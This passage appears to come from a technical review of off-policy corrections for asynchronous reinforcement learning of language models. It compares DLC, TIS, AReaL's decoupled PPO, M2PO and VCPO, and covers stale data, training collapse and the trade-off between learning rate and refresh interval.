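The model solved 33.4% of the problems before training. Each DLC run refreshed the sampler once, at step 20, 35 or 36. TIS needed two to five refreshes, and one of its three runs still collapsed. Refreshing accounts for most of the improvement over plain TIS. The rest may come from centering, the clip or both, because Li and colleagues did not run TIS with centering on this model.

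DLC and TIS with centering reached similar accuracy in the experiments that included both. On Qwen3-0.6B, DLC reached 31.7% and TIS with centering reached 32.0%. In single runs on Qwen3-8B, they reached 49.6% and 51.8%, compared with 55.3% for on-policy training. Centering alone reached 51.4% on the larger model despite a deviation of 89, so a model can move far from the on-policy result without losing much accuracy.

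A DLC step on Qwen3-1.7B took 113 seconds, compared with 50 for on-policy training. The extra pass with the sampler's weights took 54 seconds, including about 19 for a redundant computation, and reporting the 128 most likely tokens doubled the generation time. Copying the weights took about one second, so with such short responses, refreshing the sampler after every step would take far less time than the correction. DLC could save time only where generation is so slow that waiting for fresh responses takes longer than the extra pass.

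### Collapses outside the sampler's data

Without the refresh, two of three DLC runs on Qwen3-1.7B ended with lower accuracy than they started with, and their answers were only about 26 tokens long. Their measured deviation stayed at the level of ordinary variation because Li and colleagues measured it on text from the initial model, while the trainer's behaviour had changed on text that the initial model almost never writes.

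Suppose a response has 20 positions where a certain token would end the reasoning early. The sampler gives that token a probability of 0.005% at each position, but the trainer's probability has drifted to 5%. The trainer would then stop early in 64% of its responses. The sampler would do so in 0.1%, or about one response in every two batches of 512. At these positions, the ratios of all other tokens are about 0.95, which looks harmless. If the rare token appears, its ratio is 1,000, and the clip discards it. Weights, masks and centering all act on text that the sampler produced, so none of them can stop this shift.

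Li and colleagues sampled responses from the trainer and measured how much of its divergence from the initial model came from tokens that the initial model gave a probability below 0.1%. These tokens accounted for at most 14% of the divergence before the two collapses and about 90% when they occurred. With refreshes, the share never exceeded 11%. Refreshing helps because the trainer's new behaviours then appear in the training data, where the grader can penalise them.

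### Short runs with a simple optimiser

All these runs lasted 40 steps, used dense models and one kind of puzzle, and limited responses to 377 tokens. Refreshes were scheduled every 64 steps, so the stale runs trained only on the initial model's responses unless the refresh rule triggered an earlier one. Asynchronous systems normally refresh far more often. In a more realistic test with new weights after every step and data at most four versions old, TIS alone reached 52.9% and DLC 55.9%, compared with 56.8% for on-policy training. Each of these results came from a single run, and a DLC step took nearly twice as long as a TIS step.

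The optimiser was stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a learning rate of 0.01 and no momentum. Most language-model training uses AdamW, which divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size. With AdamW, a growing bias makes the updates more consistent in direction but not much larger, so the loop would probably produce steady movement instead of accelerating growth.

### Decoupled PPO in AReaL

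*AReaL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes an asynchronous system that uses decoupled PPO on models of up to 32 billion parameters. The clip's reference is the trainer just before each update, as in the PPO runs that failed for Li and colleagues. Unlike those runs, the system also uses an outer weight, the reference's probability divided by q, which accounts for all the lag that built up before the batch. Fu and colleagues chose a recent reference because clipping around the old sampler keeps the trainer close to an older, worse model.

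AReaL also limits how far generation can run ahead. For example, with a maximum staleness of 4 and a batch size of 512, it may have started at most 15 × 512 responses by the time ten updates are complete. The table shows the percentage accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model after 250 training steps. Ordinary PPO here clips around the policy that generated the data.

| Maximum staleness | AIME 2024, ordinary PPO | AIME 2024, decoupled | MATH-500, ordinary PPO | MATH-500, decoupled |
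|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.8 | 42.1 | 89.9 | 89.8 |
| 4 | 23.3 | 42.2 | 66.9 | 89.5 |
| 8 | 35.7 | 41.0 | 87.8 | 89.2 |
| 16 | 35.8 | 38.7 | 87.4 | 89.1 |
| No limit | 34.0 | 36.9 | 87.1 | 88.1 |

Synchronous training scored 42.0% on AIME 2024 and 89.2% on MATH-500. Each setting was run only once, and ordinary PPO's very low scores at a staleness of 4 suggest an unlucky run, since it scored higher at larger staleness values. The decoupled objective scored higher than ordinary PPO on both benchmarks at every staleness of 4 or more, and it lost little accuracy up to a staleness of 8. A full run on a model of this size took 14.8 hours with AReaL and 41.0 hours with its synchronous version.

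### Responses written by several versions

When new weights arrive, AReaL interrupts every unfinished response, discards the stored intermediate results for the text so far, recomputes them with the new weights and continues. This increased generation throughput by 12% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 17% for a 7-billion-parameter one, but different parts of a response then come from different versions of the model. Fu and colleagues prove that such a response is equivalent to a sample from a single policy q, which at each position has the distribution of the version that generated the token there. The probabilities logged during generation are therefore the correct denominators for token ratios.

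The mixture causes more trouble for p_old, because computing it now requires the trainer's probabilities under each weight version that generated part of the response. *AReaL* avoids this by recomputing probabilities with the trainer's current weights when a batch arrives. These probabilities work as a reference for the clip, but their ratio to the sampler's probabilities includes the effect of weight updates as well as engine mismatch. For the token with probabilities of 0.50 in the sampler, 0.45 in the trainer at the same weights and 0.54 in the trainer after some updates, recomputing after those updates would give an engine factor of 0.54/0.50 = 1.08 instead of 0.45/0.50 = 0.9.

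Guan and colleagues call this the problem of missing old logits. They warn that it makes the clipping and masking limits interfere with each other, so that a mask meant for engine mismatch starts to discard tokens because they are old. The low-resource substitute is a moving average of past weights, which Li and colleagues say resets when the masks and clips leave fewer than 90% of tokens. Guan and colleagues report that this substitute greatly improves training speed and performance.

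One can also avoid mixed responses. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets each generation process finish its current mini-batch before loading new weights, so nothing needs recomputing. Its experiments use unmodified GRPO with a small lag, and the paper makes no claim about larger lags.

### Clipping fewer stale tokens

A clip around the sampler's policy becomes more restrictive as the data ages. Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *Prosperity Before Collapse*, trained models on responses that were at least 256 updates old and found that GRPO learned more slowly and reached lower accuracy. When they removed the clip, the model learned much better at first, sometimes as well as with fresh data, so the old responses were evidently still informative, but it then collapsed. Across 90 million training tokens, the ratios furthest from one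 tended to occur where the model was undecided between several continuations, so the clip was removing choices that matter for learning.

M2PO considers only tokens that PPO could clip, which are those with a positive advantage and a lag ratio r above 1, or a negative advantage and r below 1. It averages (log r)² over these tokens and repeatedly masks the one with the largest value until the average is at most 0.04. Squaring prevents ratios above and below 1 from cancelling. If all ratios were between 1/2 and 2, an average of at most 0.04 over all tokens, not just those M2PO considers, would guarantee an effective sample size of at least 86%. In experiments, M2PO masked 0.06% of tokens, while GRPO clipped 1.22%. M2PO matched the accuracy of on-policy training on six models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and beat other methods by up to 11.2% on average.

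Other teams got mixed results with M2PO. Lei and colleagues found it a strong baseline, 1.4 points behind their own method on very old data. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the recommended threshold on data up to 12 updates old, and M2PO at times masked nearly every token before training collapsed. They suspect that their queue was harder because it mixed responses of different ages. Mixed ages cannot explain why Li and colleagues' M2PO run on Qwen3-8B ended at 0% accuracy, since all its data came from one version. Their unusual optimiser settings may be responsible, but nobody has tested that.

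### Slowing down when the data is poor

Huang and colleagues keep the old responses and reduce the learning rate when those responses become less reliable. In their collapsing runs, the effective sample size of the sequence weights fell first, then the KL divergence jumped and accuracy dropped. Their method, variance-controlled policy optimisation (VCPO), multiplies the learning rate by

√(effective sample size now / effective sample size on-policy).

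A fall from 100% to 25% therefore halves the learning rate. VCPO caps sequence weights at 8 and replaces the group mean with the baseline

b = Σ w²‖g‖²R / Σ w²‖g‖²,

where w is a response's weight, g the gradient of its log-probability and R its reward. This baseline minimises the variance when the weights are exact. It gives the most influence to responses that would move the model furthest, and computing it adds 19% to the time of a step.

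| Task | Maximum lag | Accuracy, synchronous | Accuracy, VCPO | GPU hours, synchronous | GPU hours, VCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 10 | 38.4 | 41.9 | 143 | 90 |
| MATH-500 | 10 | 72.0 | 71.6 | 134 | 93 |
| AIME 2025, with tools | 2 | 26.7 | 27.8 | 420 | 169 |

VCPO used 2.5 times less computation on the tool-use task, partly because it stopped after 220 steps instead of 300. Each step was about 1.8 times as fast. Training remained stable with data up to 128 updates old.

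In a separate test on GSM8K with a lag of 12, Huang and colleagues tried truncation and masking with token ratios, sequence ratios and geometric means, each with limits of 2 and 8. None prevented a collapse, but truncating sequence weights at 8 delayed it longest. They deliberately used older A6000 GPUs, which increase engine mismatch, so the test does not isolate the effect of lag. In Li and colleagues' run on Qwen3-8B, VCPO reached 42.6%, compared with 51.0% for TIS.

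Li and colleagues calculate sample size over tokens, while Huang and colleagues calculate it over whole responses, whose weights vary much more, so the two papers' values are not interchangeable. On the task with tools, the response-level value was 0.55 even in on-policy training, so a refresh rule with a threshold of 0.5 would trigger almost immediately.

### Learning rate and refresh interval

Both the feedback loop and VCPO imply that counting updates of lag doesn't fully measure staleness, because how far the weights move also depends on the learning rate. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) varied lag and learning rate together, using AdamW and no correction beyond GRPO's clip. The table shows the update at which Llama models collapsed on mathematics problems, which was the same for the models with 1 and 3 billion parameters.

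| Updates between refreshes | Rate 10⁻⁶ | Rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Rate 2 × 10⁻⁷ | Rate 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | stable | stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Runs collapsed when the refresh interval multiplied by the learning rate was too large. Every run with a product of at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ was stable, and every run at 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or above collapsed. Additional runs showed that training was also stable at 2.56 × 10⁻⁶. Doubling the interval therefore requires roughly halving the learning rate.

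The timing of an unstable run's collapse depended only on the learning rate. The number of updates before the collapse, multiplied by the learning rate, was always 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. For Qwen3-8B, on other data, it was 6.4 × 10⁻⁵. Song and colleagues explain this with a persistent drift in one direction, which AdamW turns into movement at a nearly constant speed, so that a run leaves the safe region after a fixed distance. The agreement is exact partly because the measurement was coarse, since they could detect a collapse only at a refresh. Still, the result was reproducible, as three random seeds gave the same collapse times at all four learning rates with an interval of 32.

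Lowering the learning rate can therefore prevent a collapse or only delay it. With 32 updates between refreshes, lowering the rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ moved the collapse from update 32 to update 320, so a developer who stopped at update 300 would have thought the problem was solved. At 8 × 10⁻⁸, a collapse at the same fixed distance would have come at update 400, but training was still stable after about 1,400 updates.

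The boundary applies to GRPO with no further correction. VCPO used a base learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and data up to 128 updates old, so the product of learning rate and data age reached 1.28 × 10⁻⁴, forty times the value at which Song and colleagues' runs collapsed. This factor only roughly indicates how much a correction can extend the stable range, because the models and data differed and VCPO lowers its learning rate when the effective sample size falls.
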